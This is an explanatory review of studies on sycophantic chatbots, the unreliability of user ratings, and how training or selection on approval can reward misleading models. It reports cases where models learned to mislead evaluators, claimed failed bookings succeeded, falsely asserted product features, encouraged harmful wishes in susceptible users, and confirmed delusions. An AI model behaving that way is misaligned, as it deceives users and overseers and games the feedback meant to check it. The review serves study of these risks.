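People have an identity to defend when they discuss politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more likely to consider themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

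This looks like the divergence that Conlon and Schwardmann didn't find, but the chatbots were different. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, and that the changes came from models made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable. So the two studies agree about ordinary models and partly agree that stronger sycophancy entrenches people more.

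In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), an ordinary model did raise people's confidence in their guesses about a hidden rule for sequences of numbers. Suppose the rule is "any even numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so a chatbot that keeps offering examples like it will make the person surer of the wrong one. An example such as 20, 4, 16 would reveal the mistake. Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic AI tends to offer examples that fit the user's guess, so even a perfectly rational user can become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

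Among 105 people who used a default GPT model, average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds (d = 0.24). People may become more confident with practice whatever help they get, so the increase alone doesn't show that GPT caused it. Another group received random examples of the true rule, which forced them to deal with numbers that didn't fit their guess. Batista and Griffiths find the harm from sycophancy by comparing the two groups.

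Sycophancy can also affect how well people do a job. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices use a chatbot to find faults in machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions and encouraged them to rely on it too much, and they performed poorly. Most users didn't notice the sycophancy. Task performance is a more direct measure of harm than a questionnaire, because a program either works or it doesn't. Naveed and Fain found no clear loss of quality in emails, but a beginner who has misunderstood why a program fails needs to be corrected.

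### How far do the results agree?

The studies are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Topic | Agreeable model compared with | Result with the agreeable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Own personal conflict | A disapproving model | Felt more in the right, less willing to repair |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, follow-up | Personal conflict | A neutral model | No more blame, no less perspective-taking |
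| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | Economic decisions | No chat | Choices less extreme, fewer errors |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic | Economic decisions | No chat | No clear change in how extreme choices were |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | A disagreeing model | More extreme and more certain |
| Bo and colleagues | Faulty programs | A less sycophantic model | Worse performance |

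Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in the comparison group. Agreeable models look harmful when compared with models that challenge the user, but mostly harmless when compared with a neutral model or no advice. A developer needs a group without the assistant to learn whether it does more harm than good, but needs to compare two versions directly when choosing between them, because the worse version can still be better than no assistant.

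The harm also depends on how sycophantic the model is. In the economic decisions, moderately sycophantic advice still contained useful information, but more strongly sycophantic advice contained little. The harm in the political and programming experiments came from models deliberately made very agreeable. These results are reassuring about typical models, but less so about an update like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

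The topic probably matters because it determines what information the assistant can offer. An explanation of how tax brackets work is valuable even if it comes with flattery. In a personal conflict, the assistant has only the user's account, and the most useful thing it can add is the other person's likely point of view, which Cheng's affirming model tended to leave out.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation requires people to expect flattery and discount it, but other studies suggest that they often don't recognise it. Participants in Cheng's live chats described the affirming and disapproving models as objective about equally often (in 7% and 8% of their written comments). Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and most of Bo's novices didn't notice the sycophancy. People may discount praise without being aware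 of it, or the chatbot's information may have outweighed its slant, but the experiments don't show which.

None of these studies measured the most important effect, which is whether an ordinary assistant makes people less willing to repair a conflict than they would be with a neutral assistant or none at all. Cheng's results make some harm plausible, but the follow-up by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests it may be smaller than the headline figures imply.

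### Did people prefer the advice that served them worse?

The ratings also differed between the studies. Cheng's participants rated the affirming model's answers higher for quality, by about half a point in the live chats. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one (by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. In the economic tasks, a developer who followed the ratings would have picked the ordinary chatbot, which gave better advice.

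However, the differences were tiny, and the two studies tested different changes. Cheng's participants were, in effect, choosing between approval and condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann's were choosing between a fairly agreeable chatbot and a very agreeable one. Both results fit the pattern in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, where sycophancy beyond the baseline didn't raise ratings.

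Users may also like some parts of sycophancy and dislike others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations and rate the chatbots in them. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. People thought well of chatbots that seemed excited and badly of obsequious ones, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations with their opinions. An update may therefore gain approval by making a model more enthusiastic, or lose it by making the model more obsequious, even if the model agrees with users' mistakes equally often in both cases.

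Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed talking to sycophantic chatbots because the chatbots validated them, but became more extreme and certain in their views because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. An assistant might therefore be able to please users without this harm by sympathising with them while still describing the other person's side.

Cheng's first experiment, which tested warm and neutral versions of both replies, offers some support for this. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, the affirming reply scored 0.64 points higher for quality and 0.83 higher for intention to return when both replies were neutral. When both were warm, its lead was only about 0.2 and 0.3 points. The evidence for this narrowing is weak, because the interval for the change in quality includes zero and the result for intention to return did not survive correction for the number of outcomes tested.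 But warmth did not weaken the influence of either verdict. People told that they had been wrong were about as willing to make amends whether the message was warm or neutral.

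## Do good ratings hold up over time?

In most of these experiments, people rated the assistant within minutes of talking to it, before they had acted on its advice or grown tired of its praise. If misplaced approval faded once users saw the results, a developer could fix its release test by asking for ratings later. Trials that followed people for weeks suggest that some of this approval fades and some lasts at least as long as the trials did.

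### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Over three weeks, people with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal topics they picked from a list of 16. The researchers chose topics that involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support for them could do real damage. The group without AI only answered surveys at the start and end.

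People liked the sycophantic version better throughout the 12 sessions. Its users felt more understood than the neutral group, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. A developer who waited three weeks before asking for ratings would therefore still have chosen the sycophantic version.

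The effects outside the conversations were small. People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic version weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral version (d = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on average, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version (d = 0.20). If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

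The result on social satisfaction is tentative for several reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to measure it but classed it as exploratory. Of their four main outcomes, only the shift in advice-seeking differed clearly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The other three were how understood people felt by other humans, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. With about 340 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly d = 0.21. Both positive findings are about as small as it could reliably detect, and it could easily have missed others of the same size. The reported difference in social satisfaction is also between users of two assistants, so it doesn't show whether users of the sycophantic one were less satisfied than people with no assistant.

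Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects add up when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is a fair point if the effects last, but nobody knows whether they grow, level off or disappear after three weeks. The effects may also be smaller in ordinary use, where many conversations don't involve questionable personal decisions.

A satisfaction rating would be a poor way to detect a drop in users' social satisfaction, even a large one. People in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, and this feeling statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. The researchers didn't randomly assign the feeling, so it may not be the cause. But if it is, feeling understood makes people approve of the assistant and also makes their friends seem disappointing, and users have no reason to rate the assistant lower for that.

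### Why did people choose the sycophantic version?

In a separate experiment, 500 people discussed a personal situation in three exchanges with each of the three versions. The versions were unlabeled and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split.

Their reasons are more informative than the percentage. People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than those who chose the other versions to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat the vote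 as a judgment of the advice's quality.

The vote seems to conflict with the policy and economic experiments, where making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic didn't raise its ratings. But the neutral version here had its validating language removed, which made it less agreeable than an ordinary assistant. People may simply dislike an assistant that is more reserved than the ones they are used to. The experiment didn't include an ordinary assistant, so it can't show whether people would have preferred the sycophantic version to an ordinary one.

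### Can people want an assistant more while liking it less?

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to go back to it). The two usually go together, but in addiction they can separate. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also separate when an AI behaves like a friend.

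The researchers made five versions of the model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They did this by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity and varying its strength. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed a personal interest in the user. Friendliness differs from sycophancy, since a friend can disagree with you, but both can make an assistant more appealing without making its answers more useful. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

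The table compares the two friendly versions with the two formal ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Average difference, friendly minus formal | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 | Fell from 11 points to 4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (could be zero) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Narrowed |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Widened |
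| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |

A test based on the first conversation would have exaggerated the friendly versions' lead in engagement almost threefold, because people gradually tired of them and warmed to the formal ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers use in training, overestimate long-term approval of this behaviour. The friendly versions were still ahead after 20 sessions, so waiting a month would have given the developer a more accurate figure without changing which version won.

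The growing sadness at the end of conversations affects how to interpret return visits, which OpenAI's head of ChatGPT has described as a sign that the company did something right. If people can want an assistant more while enjoying it less, they may keep returning to one that does little for them. This trial couldn't test that directly because participants had agreed to return every weekday. Sadness also increased mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to the end of a routine.

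Kirk and colleagues classified only 23% of participants as showing the worrying pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of a formal one, though the statistical evidence for that figure is modest.

People most liked the moderately friendly version, at half the maximum strength. They liked the friendliest version less, which fits the evidence that users don't reward unlimited flattery. But the moderately friendly version also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and put the typical 2025 model at a strength of about 0.28, below the most appealing level of 0.5. Choosing new models by how much people liked them could therefore push developers to make models friendlier before users began to like them less.

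After a month, the friendly and formal groups had the same emotional health on average (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The narrow interval rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm. A developer could have learned almost nothing about users' wellbeing from the friendly versions' higher approval.

### Were people better off for taking the advice?

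Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, looked at what people did after a single conversation with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). They recruited 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with the model, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone answered questions before and after the chat, and about 95% came back two or three weeks later.

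By then, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had. The quality of the advice therefore matters, because most people reported acting on it.

However, following the advice had no detectable advantage over a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had discussed hobbies on a combined measure of ten mood and wellbeing questionnaires. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points (interval −0.07 to 0.04). An immediate mood rating would therefore have favoured the hobby chat, but it would have been as poor a guide to later wellbeing as approval for a flatterer. Talking about a problem can be unpleasant, so a drop in mood doesn't mean that the conversation was bad.

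Luettgau and colleagues also asked people right after the chat what they thought of the advice. Their stated intention to follow it and how surprising they found it both predicted whether they later followed it. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable it was didn't detectably improve the prediction. Those ratings may still matter if they shape the intention, but a developer who wants to know what people will do should ask them directly what they intend to do. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot had flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice.

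Delayed ratings need a comparison group as much as immediate ones do. When asked at the follow-up how much better the advice had made them feel, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, where the chatbot had also offered suggestions, so the difference alone isn't strong evidence that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated or in a better position to change their lives, or may feel that they ought to report a benefit.

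The trial doesn't show that AI advice is useless. It had no control group without conversations, so we can't tell whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. A general wellbeing score may also miss specific benefits, such as solving a problem with a landlord. Participants also got a safer assistant than most users do, because a filter blocked potentially harmful messages.

Time spent using a chatbot is another common proxy for its value. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People assigned to the expressive voice spent the most time, averaging about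 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

In a month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started at the same level. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the change. The study gives developers no reason to treat longer use as a sign of benefit, though it doesn't establish that longer use caused harm.

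A chatbot can be popular and do people some good. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people who used Flourish, an AI wellbeing app, reported more positive feelings than a control group after four weeks (d = 0.23) and six weeks (d = 0.33). The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings. People used it on about 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two. Its designers measured the wellbeing they were trying to improve, which is better evidence of a benefit than frequent use.

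### What do thumbs-up rates hide?

Serious harm is too rare for trials of this size to measure well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They couldn't see what happened to users afterwards, so they measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort one of three things:

- beliefs about reality, for example when Claude confirms that a user's neighbours are spying on them;
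- value judgements, as when a user relies on Claude to decide whether a partner is a bad person;
- actions, such as when Claude writes a message to an ex-partner and the user sends it word for word.

One Claude model first screened out conversations with no obvious risk, such as plain coding help. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three risks. For beliefs, "mild" includes leaving a small factual error uncorrected, and "severe" includes confirming a delusion. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient for a four-level scale because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, and the researchers' analysis of approval depends on the distinction between them.

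Severe cases were rare, so a small A/B test would contain hardly any. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

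Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to their sample of rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall 79.8%. The paper shows the size of the differences only in a chart.

This doesn't show that users approved because of the distortion. Each user rated one conversation and never saw how a more candid Claude would have handled it. People who go to an assistant for support may rate it generously whatever it tells them. As with all thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the ratings also come only from users who chose to give them.

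Timing may also explain part of the gap. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. If these conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would put their approval rate about one percentage point above the average. The mix of subjects is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found a consistent pattern across subjects.

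Some of the approval may also be deserved. In one of the paper's examples, written to test how a training model scores answers, a parent asks how to handle a toddler's tantrum over television. Both answers say to keep the television off. The one labelled as supporting disempowerment gives firm instructions, while the other adds that the parent knows the child best. A parent with a screaming child could reasonably prefer the firm instructions.

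In conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was substantially below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude and later wrote that they "regretted it instantly". But approval was above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users appeared to have ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and most still held the belief.

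The low ratings after regret are partly a result of the method. The classifier treats expressions of regret as a sign of harm, and someone who has just told Claude that it made them do something stupid is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings for false beliefs are harder to explain this way. One would expect them if people can't object to a mistake they haven't noticed.

In the week's sample of all conversations, about 48 in every 100,000 contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 18 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because many people never go back to tell a chatbot how things turned out.

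### Would it help to ask for ratings later?

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why immediate feedback can reward misleading answers. They propose "hindsight" feedback, in which people judge an answer after seeing its consequences, and they simulate those consequences in training so that nobody has to wait for them.

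Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who needs a product with 8K resolution when none of the options has it. A model trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, which would please the customer until the product arrived. A model trained with hindsight said truthfully that none did. They also report that, in a study with human participants, people who used the hindsight-trained model were more satisfied in the long term, got more real value from their choices and regretted them less often.

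They also found that immediate satisfaction with the hindsight-trained model was associated with real benefit. This suggests that immediate ratings can be informative, but that how informative they are depends on the model. A release test compares different models, so if one gets good ratings by helping users and the other by misleading them, the ratings fail Prentice's condition in the comparison the developer needs to make.

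Shopping answers are relatively easy to judge in hindsight, because the customer can look at the product and see if the answer was wrong. Personal advice is harder to judge by its consequences. Suppose the assistant tells the man who left his friend waiting with a van that she is overreacting. He doesn't apologise, and three weeks later he finds that she has stopped calling. He might realise that the advice was bad, or he might equally decide that the assistant was right about her and rate it even more highly than before.

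Delayed ratings can even favour the worse model if it is better at keeping users from noticing bad advice. Suppose the old model gives bad advice to 100 of every 1,000 users, and 60 of them find out within a month. The new model gives bad advice to 150, but it is more persuasive, so only 45 find out. If those who find out give a thumbs-down and everyone else gives a thumbs-up, approval after a month rises from 94% to 95.5%, although 50% more people received bad advice.

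Asking users for ratings later corrects some errors. Delayed ratings would have shown that Kirk's friendly models were less engaging than they first seemed, and they would let people who regretted sending a message say so. They would not have exposed the sycophantic assistant in the three-week trial, whose users kept finding it more helpful, or helped Claude users who still believed something false. Delayed ratings are therefore better evidence that a model is bad than that it is good. If users turn against a model after living with its advice, the developer has a strong reason not to release it, but users who still approve may just not have discovered what was wrong.

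## What happens when models are trained or selected on ratings?

Ratings are most informative when nobody has trained or selected the model to score well on them. If a developer trains a model on ratings, or releases the best-rated of many versions, the score can rise for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

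### Choosing the best-rated of 20 versions

Selection can cause the problem without any training on ratings. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions that are equally useful but differ in how readily they agree with users who are wrong. Each candidate's measured rating also includes some luck, because only a sample of users rate it. With the weights from the earlier model of ratings and benefit,

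measured rating = 0.5A + luck

benefit = −0.8A

where A is a candidate's unwarranted agreement compared with the average candidate. Let A have a standard deviation of 0.2, so that agreement shifts ratings by about 0.1, and let luck have a standard deviation of 0.1 too. The standard deviation of the ratings is then √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating is about 0.26 above average. Half of that lead is luck. The other half, about 0.13, comes from agreement, so the winner's A is about 0.26 (0.13 / 0.5), and its users are about 0.21 worse off than with an average candidate. With five candidates, the loss would be about 0.13.

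If the developer collects new ratings for the winner, its lead should shrink from 0.26 to 0.13, because half of the lead came from luck in the first ratings, which doesn't carry over to the new ones. The other half comes from agreement and remains however many users rate the model.

Choosing by ratings works much better when candidates also differ in usefulness. If usefulness has a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner is on average about 0.30 more useful and 0.15 more agreeable than the average candidate, and its users are 0.18 better off. Choosing by ratings is therefore riskiest when a developer has already narrowed the candidates to versions of similar ability that differ mainly in manner.

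### When the predicted rating and the real one part ways

Training can raise a score much more than choosing among 20 finished models can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a dated but still influential study of GPT-3 models. In place of human raters, they used a large reward model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to predict its choices, and then selected or trained for answers that these predictors scored highly.

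The predicted score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. One method was to write n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. For this method, the large model's score followed

true score = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon improvement turns into decline. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. A developer who tracked only the predicted score would miss both the peak and the return to the starting value.

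Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the predictor's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the predictor may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the predictions couldn't explain the decline by itself. Gao and colleagues show that if the error is independent and follows a bell curve, harder selection still brings some real improvement, though less than predicted.

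The experiment treated the large model's scores as correct by definition. The results therefore describe a gap between predicted and actual approval, which a developer could find by asking real users. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out cases where raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Sycophancy is one of those cases, and asking more users won't reveal it if they like being agreed with.

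### Can training raise approval without making answers better?

Two studies from 2024 looked at this second gap, both using small models that newer ones have since surpassed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward for answers was a prediction of human approval, and the reward for programs was based on whether the code passed two simple tests like those people tend to write. The researchers then paid new evaluators, with a bonus for accuracy, to judge whether the answers and programs were correct, giving them three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

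Training on ratings raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes, accepting 29.6% of the wrong programs models wrote before training and 47.9% of those they wrote afterwards. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones.

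Faults in the experiment probably caused part of this result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. The trained model could rarely find the right answer, and its reward didn't depend on finding it, so the main thing it could learn was to write persuasively.

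Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, so the original finding about programs is in doubt but not refuted. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

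The correction helps show when approval is safe to train on. If the model can work out the right answer and the scorer can check it, being right is an effective way to earn approval. Personal advice often fails both conditions. When a reward model scores advice to the man who left his friend waiting with a van, it has only his side of the story, much like a reward model judging an answer about a story it hasn't read.

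### Harm to a few susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

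In therapy-style conversations, some of the simulated users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes such as taking drugs. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

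An A/B test would be a poor way to find such a fault. If approval among the susceptible 2% of users rises from 50% to 90% and stays the same among the rest, overall approval rises by 0.8 points, which looks like a small improvement. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations will see one susceptible user on average. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the harmful models often scored no worse than the original.

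The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would. It shows that a model can learn harmful behaviour from a small minority of users when their ratings serve as reward and the model can distinguish them from other users.

### Training on hearts from real users

Han and colleagues provide the best evidence from a live product, because they trained Meta AI models on predicted heart emojis and then tested them on real users. The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, with the rewards for helpfulness and safety fixed at weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

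| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received about 280 extra hearts per million answers (95% confidence interval 187 to 374). Its tone was more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also said goodbye for no reason, sometimes repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one.

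Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The April 2025 ChatGPT update, by contrast, tended to prolong conversations. The side effects of training on approval therefore probably depend on which signal a developer uses and what else is usually happening when users give it.

These results also bear on Meta's proposal to hold back any model whose predicted heart score falls. After training on hearts, the predicted score still ranked the three versions correctly by hearts, but it ranked them in reverse order of helpfulness, so a higher score no longer indicated a better model.

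Han and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised the model for rightly refusing a request, so they considered it useful mainly for tone. Their experiment shows that training on hearts can make a model less helpful. They don't report how often each version agreed with mistaken users, so it is unclear whether the training also makes a model more sycophantic.

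### Why testing on the training signal is a weak check

A release test is valuable because it can catch flaws left by training. A test that reuses the training signal, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, is likely to miss those flaws too.

Suppose a model could pick up 100 bad habits, and users would mark down 60 of them. Training on thumbs data removes those 60 and leaves the 40 that users don't mind. A release test based on thumbs data will therefore find none of the remaining 40. A different test that detects 60% of bad habits, whether or not users dislike them, will find 24 of the 40 and miss 16.

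In practice, the overlap is rarely so complete. An A/B test on live users can still reveal a fault in the reward model's predictions, or a habit that annoys people only when they see it often. The test is much less useful for finding flattery that users enjoy.

### Can a scoring rubric reward agreement by accident?

A model may still learn to agree with users even if developers don't train it on user ratings. Developers also use language models to score answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for attractive qualities such as empathy could make a model more sycophantic.

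The researchers deliberately picked 20 values likely to have this effect and asked Claude Opus to write the rubrics, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded agreement outright. The one for social harmony favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite.

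After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test answers, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on the opposites. This gap of 2.95 percentage points was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of answers, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points.

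The gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and it showed no sign of levelling off by 1,000, so longer training might have a larger effect. However, when the researchers picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach unwarranted agreement, but not that most rubrics do, and the effect on much larger commercial models is unknown.

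Even so, a release test based on approval would probably miss an increase of 2 or 3 points, because users, on average, only slightly prefer unwarranted agreement.

### Llama 4 and the contest for public votes

Developers also use public votes to select models. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, placing it second. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released.

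The company behind Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". AI News reported that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outperformed the released version when LMArena scored it.

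Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Voters may have preferred the customised version, but their votes didn't measure the quality of the model that people could download. The drop in rank suggests that much of the score came from the customisation.

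A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Developers could test many versions at once and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that two copies of the same model, submitted under different names, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from random error.

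The size of the benefit from testing several versions is disputed. Using a simulation, Singh and colleagues reported in one passage a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replies that these figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 11 points means winning about 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model, while 100 points means winning 64%.

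LMArena also argues that the advantage disappears as new users vote, and that any substantial gain must come from a better model. This is true of an advantage gained by luck, as the example with 20 candidates shows. But new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from emoticons, formatting or agreeing with users. Whether such a model is "better" depends on whether votes are the goal or a stand-in for something else.

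LMArena's first response stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison thought this missed the point, because developers could still try dozens of versions without disclosing the ones that did badly. LMArena later said that all developers could test multiple versions. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

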